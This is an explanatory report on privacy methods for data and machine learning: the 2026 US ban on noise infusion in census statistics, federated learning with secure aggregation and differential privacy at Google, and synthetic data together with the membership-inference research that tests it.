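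Early tests alarmed people who draw voting maps, and Alabama sued. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report, the case ended without blocking the method, and states across the country drew their districts from the noisy data. The bureau had by then chosen a loose privacy budget for the redistricting data, ε = 19.61, which permits a ratio of about 330 million, so the formal guarantee alone provided very little protection. Desfontaines defends such settings as the most useful ones that still gave acceptable protection in practice.

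Much of the anger arose because users could now see the errors. Swapping had distorted earlier censuses too, but the bureau kept the swapping rate secret, and many users treated the tables as exact. Desfontaines grants that the 2020 figures were also less accurate than those of 2010. One reader of Dwork's post cited Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic village in New York, where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans. The reader doubted the figure but could not tell whether it came from noise, a mistake on a form or real residents.

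### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. The order bans "noise infusion" in every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

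The text of the ban does not mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* treats both as noise. Jarosz and colleagues report some exceptions. The bureau may still round figures up or down at random or publish a random sample of records, because these methods do not alter the underlying records. It may also use synthetic data to test code, and the ban does not cover working papers or outside research in its secure data centres.

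The department defends the order on grounds of accuracy and trust. The order makes accurate and objective information the "primary objective", and a spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Bureau leaders added in August that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and the Kiryas Joel figure supports that point. According to Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, the leaders offered anecdotes but no research showing that trust had suffered.

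Opponents doubt that accuracy was the motive. Dwork and her co-signatories point to the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Dwork and Abowd, who also signed, have a stake in the matter, since she helped invent differential privacy and he led its adoption at the bureau. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from APDU, an association of people who use public data, notes that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about the order.

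### Four firms and four totals

The opponents' technical argument is that coarse totals can combine to reveal what each one hides. In an example from Dwork's post, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any firm's staff numbers would break the law, so the bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms. With illustrative figures, they are:

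| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 20 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 25 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Publicly owned firms (North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler) | 17 |

The South Bend brewery is in both the brewery total and the South Bend total, so subtracting one from the other removes it and shows that the North Bend brewery has 32 − 25 = 7 more employees than the South Bend bottler. Together those two firms employ 17, so they have 12 and 5 employees respectively. The North Bend bottler must then have 8 and the South Bend brewery 20. Publishing the harmless-looking total for publicly owned firms reduced the number of sets of staff numbers that fitted the table from 12 to one, assuming that every firm employs someone.

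The order counts rounding as coarsening, so Dwork and her co-signatories go too far when they conclude that confidentiality cannot be protected without noise. If the bureau rounded each total to the nearest five, it would publish 20, 25, 30 and 15, and an attacker could tell only that the North Bend brewery has between 7 and 13 employees.

Rounding protects privacy less reliably as the bureau publishes more tables. Dinur and Nissim's proof covers errors from rounding as well as from noise, and rounding has no equivalent of a privacy budget that the bureau could use to decide when to stop publishing. Rounding is not always more accurate either, and APDU argues that modern methods often distort figures less.

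### Effects on the survey and the next census

The order first affected the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about matters such as income, housing and commuting. In a notice of 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 figures open while staff looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later, more than 100 businesses, nonprofits and academic bodies asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the order (The Census Project, *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick*, 2026). The Census Bureau (2026) then scheduled the one-year estimates for 29 October. These estimates cover places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables.

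Smaller places depend on estimates that pool five years of answers. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it aimed to release the next set in January 2027. Four of the five years of data in that set were protected in the old way. The first five-year set made entirely without noise will be the one ending in 2029, so the full effect on small places will take several years to appear.

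Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Bureau leaders said at an August meeting that they were not discontinuing any data products. But officials at the same meeting conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), so a product could continue and still lose much of its content. Sparsely populated areas have the most to lose. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

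The bureau had planned to add noise to the 2030 census data, and it now expects to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 to show what it can offer instead. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The order may also affect which questions the census includes. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite it as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reports that by October the White House budget office was reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question and scale back standards for data on race.

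Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned the evidence for the order and the way the department adopted it. The litigation has come mainly from the other side. America First Legal, co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force new 2020 results. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that courts dismissed the original suit and a refiled version, and that in August the group asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. That case concerns the 2020 census and would not decide whether the order is lawful.

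### Who chooses the method

The order states that nobody may interpret it to conflict with any law, and Cook has said that the bureau's reading of Title 13 has not changed. The bureau therefore has the same duty to protect confidentiality, but fewer methods for doing so. Where coarsening and rounding cannot protect people, it must publish less to comply with the law.

Until 2026, the bureau could choose how to respond to a rule, like the firms in the opening section's calculation, and its scientists used that freedom to replace swapping. Title 13 did not protect their choice, because it does not specify a method and so left their superiors free to pick a worse one. The department could have set a target for accuracy and let the bureau find the best way to reach it. Several speakers at the August meeting accepted that accuracy is a policy priority but said that experts should choose the method.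 The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* likewise accepts that officials may decide how much risk to take, but warns that a policy can set goals that its methods cannot meet.

Contracts have so far protected noise infusion better than the statute has. The bureau's agreements with 12 states, which supply the employment records behind some of its job statistics, require noise infusion, and the bureau will keep using it for those statistics until the parties change the agreements. Naming a specific method makes it harder to ban, but the bureau would have had more trouble replacing swapping if that method had been named in the same way.

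The ban is itself a constraint that has already redirected research. The Census Bureau reports that its agenda for 2030 has shifted and that it is looking for new methods for the American Community Survey. That search might improve permitted techniques such as random rounding. A new administration could revoke the order, but it would not take office until January 2029, about 14 months before census day.

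## Federated learning, training without collecting the data

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its holders, who send back only model updates. The holders may be millions of phones or a few hospitals, and a central server usually coordinates them. This approach limits what an organisation collects, whereas the Census Bureau's methods limit only what it publishes, because it has to collect everyone's answers.

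Ordinary distributed training also spreads the work over many machines, but its purpose is speed. A company that already has the data divides it among computers in a data centre and can shuffle it so that each machine gets a similar mix. A federated system has to work with whatever data each phone holds. One owner may write hundreds of messages a day in Portuguese while another hardly types at all, and either phone may be offline when the server needs it.

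Federated learning also differs from on-device inference, in which a phone uses a finished model to make predictions without changing it. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, has used both. The phone suggests the next word while its owner types, and later, when it is charging and on wi-fi, it may help train the next version of the model.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They worked at Google, and their training method, federated averaging, repeats these steps:

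1. The server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the model's current parameters.
2. Each phone divides its examples into small batches and makes an ordinary training update on each batch. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each phone sends its new parameters to the server and keeps its examples.
4. The server averages the parameters it receives, giving each phone a weight in proportion to its number of examples. The next round starts from this average.

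The new value of a parameter is w = Σ (n_k/n) · w_k, where w_k is the value from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total across all phones in the round. Suppose three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The weighted average is (100 × 1.0 + 300 × 2.0 + 600 × 3.0)/1,000 = 2.5. A plain average would be 2.0 and would give each example on the first phone six times the influence of an example on the third.

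If every phone made just one update using all its data, this average would equal the result of one update on the pooled data. Phone k would return w − ηg_k, where g_k is its average gradient and η is the step size, and the weighted average of these values is w − η Σ (n_k/n) · g_k. The sum is the average gradient over all the examples.

The two results differ once phones make several updates before replying, and averaging could then produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that read handwritten digits, training each model on a different 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging benefits from this because all the phones start each round with the same model.

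Extra work on the phones saves communication, which is the main cost. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. They counted the rounds needed to reach a target accuracy and compared federated averaging with a version in which each phone computes only one gradient per round:

| Task and target accuracy | One gradient per round | Federated averaging | Reduction |
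|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shuffled among phones (99%) | 626 | 18 | 35-fold |
| Handwritten digits, mostly two digits per phone (99%) | 483 | 173 | 2.8-fold |
| Next character in Shakespeare, one role per phone (54%) | 3,906 | 41 | 95-fold |
| Next word in social media posts, one author per phone (10.5%) | 820 | 35 | 23-fold |

The paper reports that federated averaging reduced the number of communication rounds 10- to 100-fold. The reduction was much smaller in the digits test with uneven data, and with some settings federated averaging needed about twice as many rounds as the simpler method. The experiments used simulated phones and data that the researchers already had.

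### Why Google built it

McMahan and colleagues call their method "a direct application" of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose. They take the principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy and cite no statute. The report proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, but Congress never enacted it, so it placed no legal duty on Google.

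Google also had practical reasons for using federated learning that didn't depend on privacy law. Photos and typing histories can be too large to upload just to train a model. For predicting what people type, phones also hold better data than the web does, because people write messages differently from Wikipedia articles. This data is already labeled, since the next word someone types is the correct answer to the prediction.

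Privacy was still central. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective on Google's systems, calls it the "primary motivation" for federated learning. People type their passwords, and a company might choose not to store what they type even if the law allowed it. The constraint that the 2016 paper describes is therefore mainly ethical.

The GDPR may have contributed. The EU adopted it two months after the paper first appeared, following four years of negotiation, so Google could anticipate it. But there is no evidence that Google was responding to it, whereas Engelhard was responding to the announced standards for car exhaust.

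Parts of the method were also older. Other researchers had averaged separately trained models inside data centres, and Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov had trained neural networks by having participants share only some of their models' parameters. McMahan and colleagues adapted the averaging to many phones with uneven data and slow connections. Slow connections mattered so much only because the data stayed on the phones, so the privacy motive also helped bring about the communication savings.

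### What an update can reveal

Even when examples stay on a phone, the update it sends can reveal them, because the phone computes the update from them. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. If a model has a separate parameter for each word in the dictionary, the gradient from one phone is non-zero only for the words its owner typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can list those words.

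Neural networks can leak data as well. Suppose a phone trains on a single example, and one unit in the network computes wx + b, where x is a private input and w and b are parameters. If e is the rate at which the error changes with the unit's output, the gradient is ex for w and e for b. Dividing the first by the second gives x. If the two gradients are 3.0 and 0.5, the private input was 6. In federated averaging, the phone sends parameters instead of gradients, but the server can subtract the parameters it sent out to find how the phone changed them. When a phone trains on many examples, their contributions mix and this division no longer works, but more elaborate attacks can still work.

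According to Daly and colleagues, the federated systems of 2017 to 2020 relied on the company to combine the updates immediately and not look at them individually, so a dishonest or hacked server could have inferred private details.

### Hiding each update and adding noise

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the total of many updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the three phones' values are 100, 600 and 1,800 after each is multiplied by that phone's number of examples.

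| Phone | True value | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | + 730 + 410 | 1,240 |
| Second | 600 | − 730 + 950 | 820 |
| Third | 1,800 | − 410 − 950 | 440 |

The secret numbers cancel in the total, which is 2,500. Dividing by 1,000 examples gives 2.5 as before, but the server never receives the three true values. Real systems use much larger random numbers and must also handle phones that disconnect before the sum is complete.

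A dishonest company could get around this by adding fake phones to the round until it knows every value except one person's, then subtracting the known values from the total to find that person's. Daly and colleagues describe defending against this attack at scale as an open problem.

Even a correctly computed total of the phones' updates can reveal something about a person whose data is unusual, and the finished model can memorise that data. Developers therefore add differential privacy by limiting the size of each phone's update and adding noise to the total, much as DP-SGD does with individual examples. If they also limit how often each phone takes part, the guarantee can cover everything that one phone contributes, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee covered one sequence of text.

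DP-SGD relies on selecting examples at random, which is hard to do with phones because they are available only when their owners plug them in. Google instead used DP-FTRL, an algorithm that does not need random selection. It coordinates the noise across training rounds so that some of it cancels out.

The developer must also decide where to add the noise. If the server adds it, users have to trust the server. If every phone adds a little before secure aggregation, the total can contain enough noise without requiring that trust. Google used this second approach for a feature that helps people select text on a screen, but Daly and colleagues report that the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

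### Gboard

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had released more than 30 Gboard language models trained with both federated learning and differential privacy. Their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at one in ten billion. The lowest ε permits a probability ratio of 2.7 and the highest about 880,000, so the strength of a person's privacy guarantee depended heavily on which model they had helped to train.

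Much of the difference came from the number of users. The Portuguese model for Brazil reached ε = 0.994 because more than 12,000 phones took part in each round, roughly twice the usual number, and no phone joined more than two of the 2,000 rounds. The Spanish model for Spain, which has fewer users, started at ε = 8.9 in 2022, and better algorithms brought it down to 3.42. Because noise averages out better across more users, developers can protect speakers of widely used languages more easily than speakers of less common ones.

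Only the Spanish model for Spain and the English model for the United States also used secure aggregation. For the rest, users had to trust Google's server to combine the updates without inspecting them. They also had to trust it to add the noise, and outsiders could not check that it did. Google later replaced its remaining models that lacked differential privacy. By July 2025, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), every Gboard language model in use that had learned from user data had a formal privacy guarantee.

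### Moving the work back to the server

Google has since tried to reduce the need for trust by using trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is an isolated part of a server's processor and memory where even the server's administrators cannot read the data or alter the program that is running. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program, so a phone can check which code will handle its data before uploading it.

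*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gboard uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to find words missing from its dictionaries. The phone encrypts candidate words and uploads them with a list of the programs that may process them. A separate program, also inside a TEE, holds the decryption keys and releases them only to the programs on the list. Those programs count the words, add noise to the counts, and publish only the words whose noisy count passes a threshold. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can inspect it.

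The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with ε = ln 3 per phone per week, which permits a ratio of 3. Gboard's previous method, in which each phone added noise before uploading, took weeks. If the server looked at individual uploads, that method guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day, a ratio of about 22,000. But this weaker guarantee would have held even if an attacker controlled the server, while the new one depends on the TEE working as intended.

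In October 2025 Google extended the design to its Recorder app under the name "provably private insights". *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. The transcripts come from users who turned on a setting to help improve the app. Google receives only noisy totals, with ε = 1 per user in one example. "Provably" means that outsiders can check which code handles the data, although according to the paper this check is subject to known weaknesses in the hardware.

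These weaknesses include side channels, such as patterns of memory use that can reveal what a program is doing. Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new ones, so *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines TEEs with secure aggregation. If the hardware's protection fails, the cryptography still hides each person's data. Earlier versions of secure aggregation saw limited use because phones had to stay online for several exchanges with the server. In the new version, each phone submits its data in one message, and small groups of phones occasionally help to unlock a total. Google plans to use this version to check how well Android's on-device safety features detect threats.

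Google now trains Gboard models in TEEs as well. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training examples and the server does all the training. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days. Most of the others never received a task, and some received one but could not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

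Having the uploads in advance also lets the server space out each phone's contributions, so it can add less noise for the same guarantee. Google trained an English model this way and tested it on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The model used a third of the existing model's privacy budget, on a scale related to ε, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. People typed about as fast with it as with the existing model and corrected its suggestions about as often.

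The new system does not fit the original definition of federated learning, because the examples leave the phone. Researchers at a Google workshop in 2019 defined federated learning as training in which raw data stays where it is. Google's 2024 definition instead requires that people keep control of their data and of the programs that may use it. Daly and colleagues say the definition changed partly to let outsiders verify the privacy guarantee and partly because training on phones is difficult. Models trained on phones have so far had at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

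### Hospitals and drug companies

Hospitals have a stronger legal reason than Google to leave data where it is. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) notes that many health systems each hold a small share of the relevant records and cannot easily pool them. Cost is one reason, along with privacy and regulation.

In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority published *TechDispatch #1/2025*, a report on federated learning. It uses research on brain tumours as an example. According to the report, the disease and the ways of preparing and staining tissue samples vary so much that no single location held enough data to train a model. Federated learning let research institutions train one on their combined data without moving it all to one place.

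Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes a Canadian national system that is still in development, with partners testing its privacy protections. Legal limits on sharing records have given hospitals a reason to try federated learning, but hospitals still have to run compatible software at every site and check that the model works equally well for each site's patients.

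Drug companies have also used federated learning to protect trade secrets. In MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten companies trained shared models to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave, while keeping their data from one another. The data described molecules rather than people, so privacy law did little to motivate the project. Firms may want the technique even where no rule requires it.

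### What the technique settles in law

In their joint report, the European and Spanish authorities also find that the technique has several advantages for complying with data protection law. Sending updates instead of records supports data minimisation, although each participant still processes as much data as before. A single breach is unlikely to expose everyone's records, because there is no central store of them. Google's new system loses part of this second advantage because it gathers the examples on Google's servers, although they are encrypted and the keys expire.

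The GDPR still applies to federated learning. A hospital, for example, needs a legal basis, such as consent, to train on its patients' records. The EDPS warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. Whether someone could extract personal data from them depends on the system, so the organisation has to assess each case. The EDPS also notes that nobody can compare the records held at different sites, which makes errors, bias and deliberately false data harder to find.

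Organisations have less incentive to adopt federated learning than to anonymise data, because with federated learning they keep their duties under the GDPR. Bürgler argues in *Federated Learning* that the technique makes several of those duties easier to meet, including the duty to keep data secure. A company may also sometimes process personal data without consent if its legitimate interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned. Federated learning reduces those effects by leaving the data in place, which could decide a borderline case, but the test is too vague for a company to be sure of the outcome in advance.

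Federated learning also makes it harder for an organisation to meet its duty to erase people's data on request. Removing the data's influence from a trained model usually requires either the data itself or a detailed record of the training, and the central server has neither. Bürgler reports that researchers have therefore concentrated on removing a whole participant's influence at once. That would work for a person withdrawing their own phone or a hospital leaving a project, but not for one patient among the thousands in a hospital's records.

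## Synthetic data, artificial records in place of real ones

Synthetic data consists of artificial records generated by a model, often one fitted to real data. The holder of the real records can keep them, as in federated learning, and hand out substitutes that resemble them. People use the name for three practices:

- Statistical agencies publish artificial records because they may not publish the confidential ones.
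- Companies and hospitals give developers and outside partners artificial customer or patient records, so that they can build and test software without seeing the originals.
- AI developers generate text, code and worked problems to enlarge the data on which they train language models.

Privacy is the main reason for the first two practices and has little to do with the third.

### Rubin's and Little's proposals

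In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish simulated records in place of survey answers. Statisticians already filled gaps in surveys by multiple imputation, which meant fitting a model to the answers they had and drawing several plausible values for each missing one. The spread of these values showed how uncertain they were. Rubin in effect treated everyone's answers as missing. An agency would draw a fresh sample of people from the population, generate their answers from a model fitted to the real survey, and release several versions. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little suggested keeping the people surveyed and replacing only some of their values, such as sensitive or identifying ones. Rubin's version is now called fully synthetic data and Little's partially synthetic data.

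Suppose a clinic wants to share two columns of data on its 1,000 patients, their age group and whether they have a certain disease.

| Age group | Patients | With the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 30 to 59 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 60 and over | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A simple model stores the size of each age group and its rate of disease. To make an artificial patient, the program picks an age group at random, with a 20 per cent chance of picking 60 and over, and then uses that group's rate to decide at random whether the patient has the disease. The probability that a patient is 60 or over and has the disease is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 1,000 artificial patients include about 40 such patients, as the real data does. If the data has more columns, the program generates each one from those before it.

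The US Census Bureau used this column-by-column method for its Longitudinal Business Database, which holds payroll and staff numbers since 1975 for every American business establishment with paid employees. Reiter explains in *Synthetic Data: A Look Back and A Look Forward* why the older methods failed. The data comes from tax files, so both tax law and Title 13 protect it, and even the fact that a business filed taxes is confidential. Swapping records or adding noise would have ruined the data if done heavily enough to disguise the largest employers. The bureau and the tax authority were willing to publish only a synthetic version. The bureau now counts synthetic data as noise under the 2026 ban.

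### Are artificial records automatically private?

Artificial records seem safe because they describe no real person. In the section *12.3 Other applications* of his statistics textbook, Stef van Buuren writes that Rubin's proposal has "zero disclosure risk". In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) quote a European Commission research centre's view that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible".

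The clinic's table shows why this is wrong. Only one patient under 30 has the disease. The model produces that combination once in 1,000 records on average, so a release of 1,000 artificial patients has a 63 per cent chance of including it. Because the model never produces a combination that no real patient had, anyone who sees a patient under 30 with the disease in the release knows that a real one exists. Two columns hardly identify anyone, but a combination of dozens may fit only one person.

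Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, measured how much an attacker could learn about real people from artificial records. They tested five generators, two of them with differential privacy, on Texas hospital records and a sample of US census data. In each round, they drew 1,000 real records, which either did or did not include a chosen target, fitted a generator to them and gave the attacker 1,000 artificial records. The attacker then guessed whether the target had been in the real data. This membership inference attack does harm if, for example, everyone in the data has the same illness, because learning that the target is in the data reveals that they have it.

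The attacker also had 10,000 similar records to practise on. They fitted their own generators to samples with and without the target, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. Stadler and colleagues scored each target's protection as

1 − (P[guess "in" | target in] − P[guess "in" | target out])

A score of 1 means the artificial records did not help the attacker, and a score of 0 means they exposed the target as much as the real records would have.

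Targets chosen at random scored close to 1 even without differential privacy. Unusual people, such as patients with very high hospital charges, scored much lower. Under one attack, four of the five unusual Texas patients scored below 0.8 for all three generators without differential privacy, and one scored below 0.005 for a neural network called CTGAN.

The generators with differential privacy also failed at first. At ε = 0.1 the attacker's advantage should be at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, so every score should have been at least 0.89, but two of the five unusual Texas patients scored below 0.1. Stadler and colleagues traced the leak to the software, which read the range of each numerical column from the confidential data without adding noise. One very large hospital bill could widen the range of the artificial bills. When they took the ranges from another year's records, most scores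 met the guarantee.

This fix made the data less useful. The average accommodation charge was between 9,000 and 11,000 in the real samples and over 218,000 in synthetic ones, even from a generator without differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues also trained models to predict patients' risk of dying. With 1,000 records, the models were right 72.2 per cent of the time when trained on real data, 68 per cent on ordinary synthetic data and 62 per cent on synthetic data with ε = 10. They were right 70.5 per cent of the time when trained on data processed with a traditional method, based on NHS England guidance, that deletes rare rows and coarsens the rest. This method protected the patients whose rows it deleted but left three of the five unusual patients more exposed than synthetic data did. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and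 usefulness than the traditional method, and that its trade-off is less predictable.

In *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) replied that Stadler and colleagues' test was unrealistic. When the target was absent, the data contained no other unusual patients either, so an extreme value gave the target away. The attack succeeded much less often once similar patients could be present. In their own comparison on the Texas records, synthetic data gave a better trade-off than the traditional method. These results are a good reason to doubt the size of the risk that Stadler and colleagues measured, although a small hospital may have only one such patient. Sarmin and colleagues were less convincing when they also blamed the test's design for the apparent failure of differential privacy. The guarantee covers any two databases that differ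 in one record, however unusual, and correcting the software removed most of the failure.

Many companies that sell synthetic data use a test that needs less computation. They measure how far the artificial records are from the nearest real records used to fit the generator, then do the same for real records the generator never saw. The data passes if the artificial records are no closer than the unseen real ones. For *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 datasets using nine combinations of generator and source data, and in seven of the nine every dataset passed. Yet for some unusual people, an attacker shown one dataset made with their record and one made without it could tell which was which more than 80 per cent of the time. When every record was tested for one generator, the attacker was right at least 60 per cent of the time for a fifth of the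 people. The distance test can miss this risk because it detects copies, and a record can influence the output without being copied.

Resisting one attack is weak evidence that synthetic data protects privacy. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets and found that no attack was consistently the best.

Ganev, who also worked on *The DCR Delusion*, and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely only on distance tests. Vendors often claim that their products meet the GDPR's standard for anonymous data, but there is no agreed way to check this. Under European guidance, the criteria are whether someone could single a person out, link records about them or infer facts about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that generating synthetic data does not by itself prevent any of these. If they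 are right, passing a distance test does not show that a product meets the GDPR's standard.

### Building differential privacy into the generator

The clinic could protect its lone young patient by adding noise to the counts before fitting the model. Its table has six counts, for patients with and without the disease in three age groups. Like the hospital's table of age bands, it has a sensitivity of 2, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 2. The count of 1 might become 4 or 0, and a true 0 might become 3, so an artificial young patient with the disease would no longer prove that a real one exists. The clinic could then generate any number of records without further privacy loss, because the generator would use only the noisy counts.

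Wide tables are harder because twenty yes-or-no columns have more than a million possible combinations, and adding noise to the count for each one would overwhelm the real counts. PrivBayes, one of the generators that Stadler and colleagues tested, identifies the most closely related columns and adds noise to counts for small groups of them, so it can miss relationships outside those groups. Almost 30 years after Rubin's proposal, Reiter wrote that no differentially private method could yet produce accurate synthetic data for a large, complex survey with strong privacy. The Census Bureau was therefore planning to create synthetic data for the American Community Survey without a formal privacy guarantee.

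A newer method, Private Evolution, uses a foundation model, meaning a large model that has already been trained on broad data. Zinan Lin and colleagues introduced it for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) extended it to text. For restaurant reviews it works like this:

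1. Ask the model for a batch of random reviews.
2. Convert these and the private reviews into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.
3. Count one vote from each private review for the artificial review closest to it.
4. Add noise to the vote counts, and draw artificial reviews in proportion to the results.
5. Ask the model for variations on the reviews drawn, and repeat from step 2 with the new batch.

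A private review affects the outcome only through its vote in each round. If the noise is usually a few votes, an artificial review with 300 votes keeps its lead, but the noise hides whether any single vote was cast. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that an organisation can use a commercial model without trusting the company that runs it, because the private reviews never enter the model. The method needs a model that can produce something close to the private data. Where none exists, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) uses computer graphics and physics simulators instead.

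In April 2025 Apple described a similar system for improving its email summaries. A language model writes artificial emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and Apple sends their embeddings to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails the devices choose most often. It can then write variations, such as an invitation to play soccer, repeat the process, and use the results to train or test its models.

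Apple says it does this because of its own rule against training foundation models on users' private data, and cites no law. Its description gives no value for ε, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the guarantee is. The system also fits the complaint by Yew and colleagues that differential privacy helps companies learn from data they would otherwise not use.

### Generated text for training language models

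Developers of language models now generate training data on a far larger scale. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it generated about 10 trillion tokens for models trained on up to 22 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly web pages that a model had rephrased.

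Developers most often cite a shortage of suitable text as their reason for using synthetic data. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, write that human text falls far short of what larger models need. They found that rephrasing a limited set of documents was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much data as repeating them. The shortage is worse outside English. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 13 trillion tokens of general English and 1.1 trillion of Korean, and the model's developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens to help fill the gap. Some kinds of text are rare in every language. People seldom write out each step of their reasoning, so the K2 Team had models solve about 250 million maths problems and kept the working.

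Researchers also use synthetic data to save computation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rephrased web pages trained a model 7.7 times faster than an open collection of ordinary ones. Small models can do much of the rephrasing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that for most prompts, using generators with more than 1 billion parameters gave almost no benefit. The models being trained still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

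Developers can also generate examples that a computer can check. *No Second Run* (2026) describes turning proposed changes to software projects into tasks that a program can run. AI agents attempted the tasks, and 1.1 million of their attempts passed the checks and filters, yielding more than 100 billion tokens. However, the K2 Team did not verify most of its synthetic data, because a solution with a wrong answer still contains many correct steps and strict filtering would have made the data less varied.

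Law has some influence, mainly through copyright. In *It's All Training* (2026), the AI company Pleias notes that copyright covers most web pages and that some site owners now block the programs that collect them. Pleias built a training set of almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and other open material. Solar Open's developers generated data only with openly licensed models to comply with licences, but this affected their choice of model more than their decision to use synthetic data.

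These projects handle privacy in a separate step. Generating synthetic text does not necessarily remove personal information, since a rephrased web page can still name the person it describes. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, mask personal information in the text they collect themselves, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes filtering personal information out of the synthetic text as well.

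### One name, several causes

Confidentiality rules led to much of the statistical work on synthetic data. Reiter (2009) writes in *Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation* that agencies are "ethically and often legally required" to protect the people they survey. Rubin and Little made their proposals to meet that requirement, drawing most of their method from earlier work on missing data. Experts at first dismissed the idea as impractical. Agencies had already begun to release partially synthetic data when Reiter published the first valid methods for analysing it in 2003. The bureau made a synthetic version of its business database because the law prevented it from publishing the real figures.

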